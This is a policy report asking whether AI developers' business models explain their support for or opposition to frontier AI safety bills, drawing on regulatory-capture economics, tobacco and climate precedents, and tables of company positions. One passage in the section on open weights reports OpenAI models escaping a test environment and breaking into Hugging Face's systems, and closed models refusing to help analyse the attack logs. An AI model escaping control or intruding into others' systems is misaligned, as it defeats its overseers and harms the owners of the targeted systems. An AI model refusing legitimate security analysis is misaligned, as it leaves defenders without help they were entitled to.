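# Do AI developers' business models predict their stance on frontier AI regulation?

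## The dispute and the companies in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have drafted rules for the companies that develop these models, asking them, among other things, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some of the companies have endorsed bills, others have lobbied against them, and OpenAI has done both. Critics of the companies that endorse bills say a company asks for safety rules when the rules would hurt its competitors more than itself.

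### The accusation

The best-known version came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar". On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to 404 Media, Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged AI companies to be open about what they build.

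Sacks criticized Anthropic again in August 2026, after leaving the czar's post. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his full argument that Anthropic plays on fear of AI to win regulation so stringent that only Anthropic can easily comply, which would drive startups and open-source models out of the market. Sacks also objected to any regulatory agency for AI, comparing one to the DMV, the American offices that license drivers, and predicting long queues of models waiting for approval.

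Arthur Mensch makes a similar case as a competitor. He runs Mistral, a French developer that releases its models for anyone to download. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he dismissed the warnings of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as "mostly distraction tactics". He told Le Monde in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* that extreme risks "are still science fiction". He said the real near-term danger was influence over how people think and vote, and that the people who talked about extreme risks owned the tools for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), citing Le Monde, also attributes to him the claim that some large companies use exaggerated fears of extinction to lobby for rules that would entrench them and lock out smaller competitors. The wording of that claim is the institute's.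 The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale AI risks, and it ranked Mistral last of nine companies on safety.

Mensch's other statements suggest the paraphrase is fair. In June 2026, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that in September Mistral accused some companies in the sector of using the moment to strengthen their market position.

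Mensch gave his fullest reasoning under oath, before a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. He argued that regulation favours big companies because only fairly solid ones can bear its cost. He added that companies also compete to influence how officials apply new rules, and that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral has. The one supporting figure in the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), is that Mistral employs five people on compliance. Mensch called this tiresome but affordable, and said the same burden would frighten off a new founder. But five people out of a staff of 1,000 is weak evidence of a crushing cost, and he was talking about European data-protection, copyright and AI law as a whole, not about safety tests for frontier models. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2025 he had described European AI regulation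 as "workable".

Mensch has a commercial interest of his own. In July 2026 he urged businesses to choose open-source models over closed ones, and Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, remarked that "the pitch ends at Mistral's door". In September Mensch called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". In the same interview, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *'A cover for the negligence'*, he mentioned the monitoring systems that Mistral supplies to its business clients. If a possible gain is a reason to doubt Anthropic's case for regulation, it is equally a reason to doubt Mistral's case against it.

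### The replies, and a third view

Anthropic replies that it asks for rules that fall on companies like itself. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) cites SB 53, the California frontier AI law that Anthropic endorsed, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption, and it counts startups among its most important customers. In August 2026, Amodei said more broadly that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers down and give smaller competitors an advantage.

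The revenue exemption answers the part of the charge that concerns startups. It does less to answer the part about open models, because it protects small companies whether or not they release their models and doesn't help large companies that do. Mistral aims for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and at that size its revenue would no longer exempt it. Amodei's only stated position on open models is that he favours rules that leave room for them while dealing with their particular risks. The exemption also leaves Anthropic's motive unclear. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", and a company that expects that accusation has a reason to include an exemption whatever else it hopes to gain.

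OpenAI, the other main target, told Axios that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, which it has not described in detail. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* nevertheless reports that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open models.

A third view is that most AI companies oppose any rule that would bind them. Google and Meta fought SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill. According to the Future of Life Institute, both also sought lighter treatment of general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European law too. On this view, companies that ask for rules are the exception, and the more common danger is that industry blocks effective rules.

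The phrase "regulatory capture" covers both dangers, which causes some confusion. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the process by which "industry co-opts regulatory regimes to prioritize private over public welfare". The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for the paper worried chiefly about capture that leads to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. Sacks and Mensch use the phrase more narrowly, to mean that a company supports regulation when it expects the rules to cost its rivals more than itself. This report calls that claim the capture hypothesis.

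A rule may be good even if the capture hypothesis is right about a company that supports it. Kahn compares AI regulation to food-safety rules in San Francisco. Large chains probably find those rules easier to follow than small owners do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The accusation of motive concerns what companies want from regulation, which is a separate question from how regulation affects competition.

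### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Much of the dispute concerns whether developers release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. A model often has many billions of weights, stored in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

A developer can keep that file on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request then passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account, change the model for all users at once, or withdraw it. The explainer *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in 2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

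Alternatively, the developer can publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". ("Open-source" strictly means that the developer also publishes the training data and code, but people in the policy debate often use the two terms interchangeably.) Copies are then stored on computers the developer doesn't control. The owners of those computers can train the model further on their own data, which can take just hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and some will do this to weaken its safeguards. The developer can issue a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or make anyone install the new one. That is the basis of Amodei's case against releasing the most capable models as open weights.

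Supporters of open weights see the same fact as the main advantage, because no single company decides who may use the model. They found an example in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, and the company turned to open models it could run itself.

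A closed developer can already monitor users or shut a model down on demand, but an open-weight developer may have no way to do either after releasing the weights. A law requiring these measures would therefore burden open-weight developers more, even if its drafters never considered competition.

### Four types of company

Four types recur in the policy record, and they differ in what they sell.

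- A **closed-API developer** keeps its best models' weights private and sells access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI are the main examples.
- An **open-weight developer** releases its main models for anyone to download and run, as Mistral does.
- A **cloud partner** earns money by hosting other developers' models, often while owning shares in those developers or building models of its own. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all do this.
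- A **smaller lab** develops models but falls below the coverage threshold of most frontier rules, meaning the level of revenue, spending or training compute at which a rule starts to apply. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is one. Hugging Face belongs roughly here too, though it is more a host than a developer.

Nvidia fits none of the four. It sells the chips that nearly everyone else uses to train and run models, so it gains from almost any new model, open or closed.

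Axios argues that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. If open models win, AI becomes more of a commodity, which puts pressure on the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Axios adds that restricting open models could also hurt closed companies by raising the cost of AI and slowing its adoption. So even in the simplest case, a closed developer with open rivals has financial reasons both to support restrictions and to oppose them.

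The table below shows the main companies in late 2026. Anthropic's figures come from Kahn, and Mistral's come from Mensch's testimony to the Assemblée nationale. For the other companies, the scale column gives either a rough lower bound on yearly revenue or an earlier valuation with its year. This is enough to show which companies are far above a $500 million threshold.

| Company | Chief source of revenue | Openness of its best models | Scale | Ownership ties |
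|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to Claude models | Closed | $65bn a year at its August 2026 pace; valued at $965bn in May 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are investors |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and API access | Closed; also releases the open-weight gpt-oss | Above $10bn a year | Microsoft is a major shareholder |
| Google | Advertising, then cloud services | Gemini closed; also releases the open-weight Gemma | Above $300bn a year (Alphabet) | Part of Alphabet; investor in Anthropic |
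| Meta | Advertising | Muse Spark closed; earlier Llama models open-weight | Above $150bn a year | Mark Zuckerberg holds voting control |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Own MAI models closed; smaller Phi models open-weight | Above $250bn a year | Investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | Nova closed; also releases the open-weight Ergo | Above $600bn a year | Investor in Anthropic |
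| xAI/SpaceX | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Grok closed; some older versions open-weight | Above $10bn a year (SpaceX) | xAI is part of SpaceX |
| Nvidia | Chips for AI | Nemotron open-weight | Above $100bn a year | Investor in OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face |
| Mistral | AI agents and custom applications for large organisations; hosted models | Open-weight | Aims for €1bn in 2026; valued at €12bn; 1,000 staff | ASML, Nvidia and Microsoft are investors |
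| Cohere | Models and software for businesses | Has released weights, often for non-commercial use only | Valued at about $7bn in 2025 | Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce are investors |
| Hugging Face | Paid accounts and hosting | Hosts others' open models; releases small ones | Valued at $4.5bn in 2023 | Google, Amazon and Nvidia are investors |

Few companies in the table fit cleanly into one type. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and give away others. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, the most prominent sceptic of open frontier models, and releases an open-weight model of its own. Meta, long the company most identified with open weights, launched a closed model in April 2026 but still makes its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. The mixing continued in October, when several Western technology companies released open models within one week, according to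 *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026).

Mistral gives its weights away, but it also hosts its models and charges by use. Mensch told the inquiry that it charged €1 per million tokens (the small chunks of text a model handles) that a customer sends and €3 per million that the model generates. Clients who prefer to run Mistral's platform on their own machines pay for a licence and for help in using it. He also described releasing open models as a way to displace established players, so openness is partly a competitive strategy. Nolan (2026) observes in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that the company is still trying to reach the frontier.

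These overlaps limit what a comparison by type can prove. For example, OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 industry letter in support of open weights and Anthropic did not, though all three sell mostly closed models. The comparison covers eleven companies with many shared investors, so two firms that take the same position may be acting on one shared interest rather than two separate ones.

### Why Chinese developers play little part

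Chinese companies are important competitors. Their open-weight models have surged in popularity, and American officials accuse some of the companies of copying American models. Their views on regulation are much harder to observe. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have taken no public stance on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Beijing has told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval.

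The visible policy work of Chinese developers mostly runs through the state. DeepSeek helped to draft a voluntary national standard on security for generative AI, and Alibaba helped to draft a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. Helping to draft a standard is weak evidence that a company wanted it, because the company may not have been able to refuse. One exception to this state-led work is an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed and no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Western companies can be compared by the bills they endorsed, the letters they signed and the lobbying they paid for, and one signature is not an adequate substitute for that record.

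## What each explanation predicts

An endorsement or a lobbying payment shows which side a company took, but companies can take the same side for different reasons, and the capture hypothesis is one of several explanations. Economists have studied why companies in other industries support or oppose regulation for decades, and their theories help predict what an AI developer would do under each motive.

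### Why companies ask for regulation

The accusation against Anthropic has its roots in the work of the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have associated him with the idea ever since.

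Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, limits on new competitors, help with related products, and fixed prices. He used American oil refiners to explain why companies often prefer rules to money. The refiners had won quotas on imported oil when they might have asked for cash. Stigler argued that they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. From this he hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet is a version of this hypothesis.

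Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks mostly on short journeys, so he expected tighter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He found them, and he also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

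Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers may likewise reflect their political influence, whatever the large companies backing the bill hoped to gain.

Later writers have found Stigler's thesis too strong. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine is safe far more easily than small innovators can. Under this version, a company could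 sincerely want a safety rule and also gain from it.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when such a gain is large enough to matter. Raising rivals' costs means gaining from a rule or practice that burdens competitors more heavily, even if one also pays to comply. They imagined one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost:

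ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The term ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to the price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The dominant firm then gains only if the small firms' marginal cost rises more than twice as much as its own average cost. If buyers would leave at the slightest price increase, the dominant firm gains nothing.

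Salop and Scheffman add a case that the capture hypothesis leaves out. If something already keeps new firms out of an industry, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's profits, provided that buyers have few alternatives and marginal costs rise faster than average costs. A company could then support a rule out of self-interest without expecting it to hurt rivals more than itself.

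The theory fits AI safety rules imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional literature concentrates on variable costs, which grow with output. Writing a safety plan costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. This fixed cost doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it has little effect on prices until a competitor closes or a founder decides not to start a company. Anyone who claims that safety paperwork enriches large developers therefore needs to show that it keeps companies out of the market.

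From 1976, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules as a government economist, looking for ways to make them cheaper. He found that people in the affected industries sometimes feared he would get rid of the rules. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close.

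In Yandle's account, the bootleggers' profit from a rule doesn't make the Baptists' moral support for it insincere. Yandle's two groups are separate people, but an AI company can contain both. Its researchers may fear the technology while its investors see an advantage in the rules. The company may then have no single "real" motive. It is more useful to ask whether the company would still support the rule if one of the motives disappeared.

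### When a company gains from a rule

A simple condition brings these ideas together. A company gains from a rule if

D + S + R > F + T + L

The terms on the left are the profit the rule diverts from rivals (D), the value the company places on lower risk (S) and the value of a better reputation (R). The terms on the right are the fixed cost of compliance (F), the cost of delay (T) and the cost of liability (L), which is what the company expects to pay if someone holds it legally responsible for harm.

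Under the capture hypothesis, D is decisive because the company would not support the rule without the profit from rivals. The belief hypothesis makes S decisive, since it holds that a company's stance follows from what its leaders and staff think about the dangers of AI. R is harder to assign to either hypothesis. It should be large for a company with a strong safety identity, meaning one that was founded to put safety first and is publicly known for doing so. Such a company could lose customers and staff by opposing a popular safety bill, even if its leaders had stopped worrying about the risks.

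In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, testing and reports. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million. Critics such as Mensch have this unequal burden in mind.

But the larger company doesn't necessarily profit from the rule. Suppose the rule also delays its new model by a week, at a cost of $20 million in profit. That brings its loss to $25 million, before any liability. If the rule drives ten of the $50 million companies out of business, and the large company picks up a tenth of their combined sales at a 40% profit margin, it gains $20 million, which is less than it lost. At the same margin, taking 1% of the sales of another $10 billion company would add $40 million in profit. A large developer looking for profit from regulation should therefore care more about its large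 rivals than about startups.

With an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company now pays nothing. The large company loses whatever it would have gained from the startups' departure, but in this example that gain was never enough to justify its support, so giving it up is weak evidence of good faith.

Open-weight developers face an additional cost because they can't recall a released model or, as the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, guarantee its safeguards. Suppose a model has a flaw that causes $5 million of damage a year, and the law makes its developer pay. A closed-API developer discovers the flaw after one year, withdraws the model and pays $5 million. An open-weight developer also discovers it after one year but can't recall the copies. If people use them for five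 years in all, it pays $25 million. The difference comes from how the developer released the model, whatever the developer's size.

A rule that only required a published safety plan would affect closed and open-weight developers similarly, so a closed developer that wanted to use regulation against open-weight rivals would gain little from it. It would gain more by asking for rules that require developers to monitor users or shut models down on demand, or that make them liable for what other people do with modified copies.

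### Five explanations

At least five explanations could account for a company's stance. They overlap, but they make different predictions about the details of the rules a company asks for and about what it does when its business changes.

If companies support regulation because it gives them a cost advantage, the supporters should be those whose close competitors would pay much more to comply. They should want coverage thresholds low enough to include those competitors. Their support should weaken if they begin releasing their own weights, because the rule would then burden them too.

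Many companies may want to avoid costs. They would oppose any rule that covers them, ask for thresholds that leave them out, and take little interest in rules for others. A smaller lab might accept a bill with a high revenue threshold, then turn against it as its own revenue approached the threshold. This prediction is harder to make when a bill sets a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics. As Ball points out, the frontier moves so quickly that such a threshold eventually covers smaller firms, so even a lab that is exempt today has a reason to worry about the bill.

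A company may also support a weak rule, even if it would prefer none, because it expects a stricter one otherwise. In the United States, such a company should want federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Its support should rise when strict state bills look likely to pass and fall when they look less likely to. *Market responses to global governance* describes a related pattern in climate policy, where firms under lax domestic rules can gain from international agreements that keep those rules lax. Its main example is the European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008.

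Companies that sell chips or cloud services have a different interest, because they sell more when people train and run more AI models. Stigler observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread, and AI models are to chips what bread is to butter. A chip maker should therefore oppose limits on models even when the limits apply only to other companies. It should especially favor open weights, since cheap models leave customers with more money for hardware. A cloud partner has the same interest in principle, but it may also own part of a closed developer or sell closed models of its own, which would give it a conflicting interest.

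Finally, leaders may believe that frontier AI is dangerous. If so, they should accept duties that cost their own company money and want thresholds based on a model's danger, regardless of who built it. Such thresholds could exempt startups whose models pose little risk but cover a powerful open-weight model from a small company. New evidence about the risks should affect these leaders' stance more than a change in their company's business.

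| Explanation | Who supports a rule | Thresholds and terms they seek | What happens when the business changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost advantage | Companies that would pay much less than their close rivals, often large closed-API developers | Thresholds that cover those rivals; duties to monitor use and shut models down | Support weakens if the company releases its best weights or loses its cost advantage |
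| Avoidance of cost | Almost no company that the rule covers | Thresholds high enough to leave themselves out | Opposition grows as the company nears the threshold |
| Weak rule to head off stricter ones | Companies of any type that expect worse otherwise | Light, uniform duties with federal preemption; the exact threshold matters less | Little change, unless the threat of stricter rules fades |
| Complementary products | Chip makers and cloud partners, for rules that spread the use of AI | High thresholds and freedom to release weights | A cloud partner becomes less keen on open weights as its income from closed models grows |
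| Belief | Companies whose leaders expect severe harm, whatever they sell | Thresholds that follow danger; duties that also burden the supporter | Support continues, but changes with evidence about risk |

The first and last explanations both predict that a large closed developer with worried leaders will endorse a safety bill, so its endorsement can't show which is right. Large closed developers with less worried leaders are more informative. They have much the same cost advantage, so if they oppose the bill, cost advantage can't be the whole explanation. If an open-weight developer supported a duty to shut models down, that would be even stronger evidence that beliefs about risk shape a developer's stance. But those beliefs may also have led some companies to keep their models closed, which makes the effects of belief and business model harder to separate.

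### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The tobacco company Philip Morris is the obvious precedent for the capture hypothesis. In 1997 it joined other manufacturers in suing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop it from regulating cigarettes. In February 2000, a month before the Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers, Philip Morris announced that it was open to regulation. It then lobbied for years for a law giving the FDA the power it had fought in court, and Congress passed one in June 2009.

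By then Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, about 28%, according to Investor's Business Daily. The law restricted advertising, which helps famous brands stay ahead of lesser-known ones. It also required FDA approval for new tobacco products but exempted those already on sale in February 2007. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and Philip Morris led the market.

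Its competitors agreed. In Convenience Store News's *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called the proposal the most anti-competitive bill "in decades". Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called an earlier version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Many public-health groups also supported the law, which makes it a very good example of Yandle's theory. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* traces the legislation to long negotiations in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of those groups and Philip Morris.

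But company documents and later research also point to other motives. Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, examined a nearly identical bill that had failed in the previous Congress. Philip Morris's reputation had collapsed in the 1990s, and its stock had lost $83.2 billion in value in 1998 and 1999. The company hoped regulation would make it look like a normal business again. According to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), the company's market research indicated that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe.

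Philip Morris also regarded regulation as inevitable. Barker reports that it preferred a law from a Republican Congress to a harsher one later from Democrats. It also cared a great deal about liability. When a draft bill in 2000 dropped a provision that would have shielded it from damages in state courts, its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The law that finally passed overrode state and local standards for tobacco products, though it gave states more freedom over advertising and sales.

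Barker even doubted that the advertising rules would help Philip Morris much. A 1998 legal settlement had already severely restricted advertising, and reducing it further would probably shrink the whole cigarette market. He concluded that the industry's split over the bill "remains a mystery".

Someone who knew only which companies supported the law would probably have explained their support by cost advantage. The documents suggest that reputation, liability and fear of a stricter law mattered at least as much. Outsiders don't have a comparable archive for AI companies, so they should be less certain about those companies' motives. The tobacco case is also a poor guide to the role of belief. Philip Morris denied in 1994 that anyone knew whether smoking caused cancer, and its change of position six years later can be explained without a new concern for smokers' health.

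### Companies that supported climate regulation

In a larger test, the political scientist Amanda Kennard studied why some companies lobby for climate laws that raise their own energy costs. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) begins with a model of two firms selling the same product. Each firm has some amount of "green capital", her term for anything that makes climate rules cheaper to follow, such as newer machinery or access to hydroelectric power. Regulation at level r adds r/F to the cost of each unit made by a firm with green capital F.

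When both firms choose how much to produce, the profit of firm 1 is

(1/9) × [α + r × (1/F₂ − 2/F₁)]²

where α stands for the size of the market. Stricter regulation raises this profit only if the part in round brackets is positive, which requires F₁ to be more than twice F₂. A small advantage isn't enough, because the firm's own extra costs then outweigh the sales it takes from its rival. With two firms, only one can gain from regulation.

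Kennard extends the model to foreign competitors exempt from the rule. If the rule covers all five firms in a market, a firm gains from it when its green capital exceeds 1.25 times the average (harmonic mean) of its rivals'. If two of the five are foreign and exempt, the threshold doubles to 2.5 times the average of its domestic rivals'. The same logic should apply to American AI developers. The more business they expect to lose to Chinese models that an American law doesn't cover, the larger the advantage they would need over domestic rivals to benefit from the law.

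Kennard tested her theory on a 2009 bill that would have limited American carbon emissions through tradable permits. The bill passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. She identified 8,216 publicly traded companies, but missing data reduced the sample to 2,722 in one of her main regressions and 531 in the other. She counted a company as a supporter only if it both disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. To estimate what the bill would cost a company's competitors, she looked at how many of them were in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity or that had coal reserves.

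Companies with high-cost competitors were more likely to support the bill. When either measure of competitors' costs was one standard deviation higher, the probability of lobbying for the bill was about 70% higher, relative to the base rate. Whether a company was itself in a high-cost area made little difference, and the estimate was not statistically significant. That result fits better with companies seeking a cost advantage over competitors than with companies simply avoiding costs, although location is a crude measure of what a company would pay.

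Kennard says her finding is a correlation, but it's hard to see how company leaders' own beliefs about the climate could have produced it, since they don't decide where their competitors' coal is. AI has no equivalent of coal deposits. Developers choose whether to release their weights and how much to spend on safety, and the people who make those choices also decide which bills to support.

Her article also describes Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, which opposed a state renewable energy requirement in 2004. Voters approved it, and Xcel then discovered that the rule burdened its competitors' older gas plants far more than its own. It gained market share, and by 2007 it had joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. Because Xcel changed its position after learning more about its costs, its reversal is much better evidence for cost advantage than an endorsement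 would be.

In Kennard's model, when officials already dislike regulation, supporters of regulation have little reason to spend money on lobbying, while opponents must keep spending to stop supporters from changing the officials' minds. A supporter may therefore spend little because it is unlikely to succeed, so low spending doesn't prove that its public statements were insincere.

### The problem of small numbers

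Kennard had thousands of companies to compare, but only about ten companies in the frontier AI market matter to this dispute, so a single exception can change the result.

Suppose that four of eleven companies are closed-API developers and that four of the eleven support a bill. If the supporters are exactly the four closed developers, the pattern looks convincing, because shuffling the positions at random would produce it only once in 330 tries, or 0.3% of the time. Now suppose just two companies switch positions, so that one closed developer opposes the bill and one open-weight developer supports it. A match at least that good would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and most researchers would no longer call the result statistically significant.

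Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if the companies were independent, and many share investors. Adding more bills doesn't solve the problem, since a company's second endorsement may come from the same policy and the same few executives as its first.

The traits that might explain a company's stance tend to occur together. Anthropic and Mistral differ in openness, in size and in what their leaders say about extreme risks, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Separating these explanations would require companies with unusual combinations of traits, such as a closed developer whose leaders aren't worried about extreme risks, and there are few of them.

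Researchers also have to decide what counts as support. A company may endorse a bill after winning amendments, stay neutral in public while its trade association lobbies against it, or support a national law mainly because it would override a state one. OpenAI could be classed as a supporter or not, depending on the bill. Under Kennard's definition, a company that praised a bill but disclosed no lobbying on it would not count as a supporter, though it would under a looser one. With eleven companies, that choice could create or remove a pattern.

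Details of what companies asked for can partly make up for the small sample, because a company reveals more by requesting a costly duty for itself than by signing a letter. Changes over time can also help. When a developer starts or stops releasing the weights of its best models, the amount a rule would cost it changes, while its founders and investors mostly stay the same. If its stance changes too, cost is a likely reason, unless its leaders first changed their minds about the risks and stopped releasing weights for that reason.

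## Company positions on American AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills aimed at developers of frontier AI. The bills covered many of the same companies but differed in strictness, so a company's positions on all four are more informative than its endorsement of any one.

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down models they controlled, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
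- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025.
- New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have a safety plan and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.
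- Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish similar plans and pay an independent auditor to check each year that they comply. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

SB 1047 was by far the harshest bill. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. A year later, the same committee (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch", with fines of no more than $1 million per violation.

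The Illinois law falls between the two. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly audit as its main advance on the California and New York laws. The audits begin in January 2028. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum fine under the Illinois law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

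### Who supported and opposed the bills

The table below uses four codes. "Support" and "oppose" mean that a company or its chief executive publicly took that position. "Association only" means that a trade association opposed the bill and the member company made no statement of its own. "No public stance" means that no position appears in material from the Future of Life Institute or the California committee, in the companies' letters, or in press coverage, so a company may have taken a position that these sources don't include.

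| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | Support | No public stance | Support |
| OpenAI | Oppose | No public stance | No public stance | Support |
| Google | Oppose | Association only | Association only | Association only |
| Meta | Oppose | Association only | Association only | Association only |
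| Microsoft | Oppose | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |
| Amazon | Association only | Association only | No public stance | Association only |
| xAI | Support | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

The Future of Life Institute marks Anthropic and OpenAI "N/A" on the RAISE Act. Both companies welcomed the law only after Governor Hochul signed it, when their support could no longer help it pass, so the table lists no stance for them. The institute doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, so the blanks in their rows are less reliable than the other blanks.

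The table omits four of the eleven companies in this dispute. The same records contain no position for Nvidia or Cohere, and only European positions for Mistral. None of the codes fits the position of the fourth company, Hugging Face. It wrote to California legislators in August 2024 with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a research group. Mozilla (2024) said the three had "deep concerns" about SB 1047, but their letter also described the bill's possible benefits and suggested ways to reduce the harm to open-source developers.

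OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft openly opposed SB 1047. None of the seven companies openly opposed any of the three later bills, and all eight cases of opposition to those bills came through associations. The later bills were milder, so companies may have had less reason to oppose them. They may also have decided that openly opposing a safety bill was bad publicity.

### Checking the Future of Life Institute's record

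Most of the table comes from the institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute isn't a neutral source, because it campaigns for AI regulation and was a registered supporter of SB 53. The index's entries on who supported and opposed each bill mostly match the original documents, but those documents don't support four of its details.

In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that national security is a matter for the federal government. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, but OpenAI objected to neither of these in the letter.

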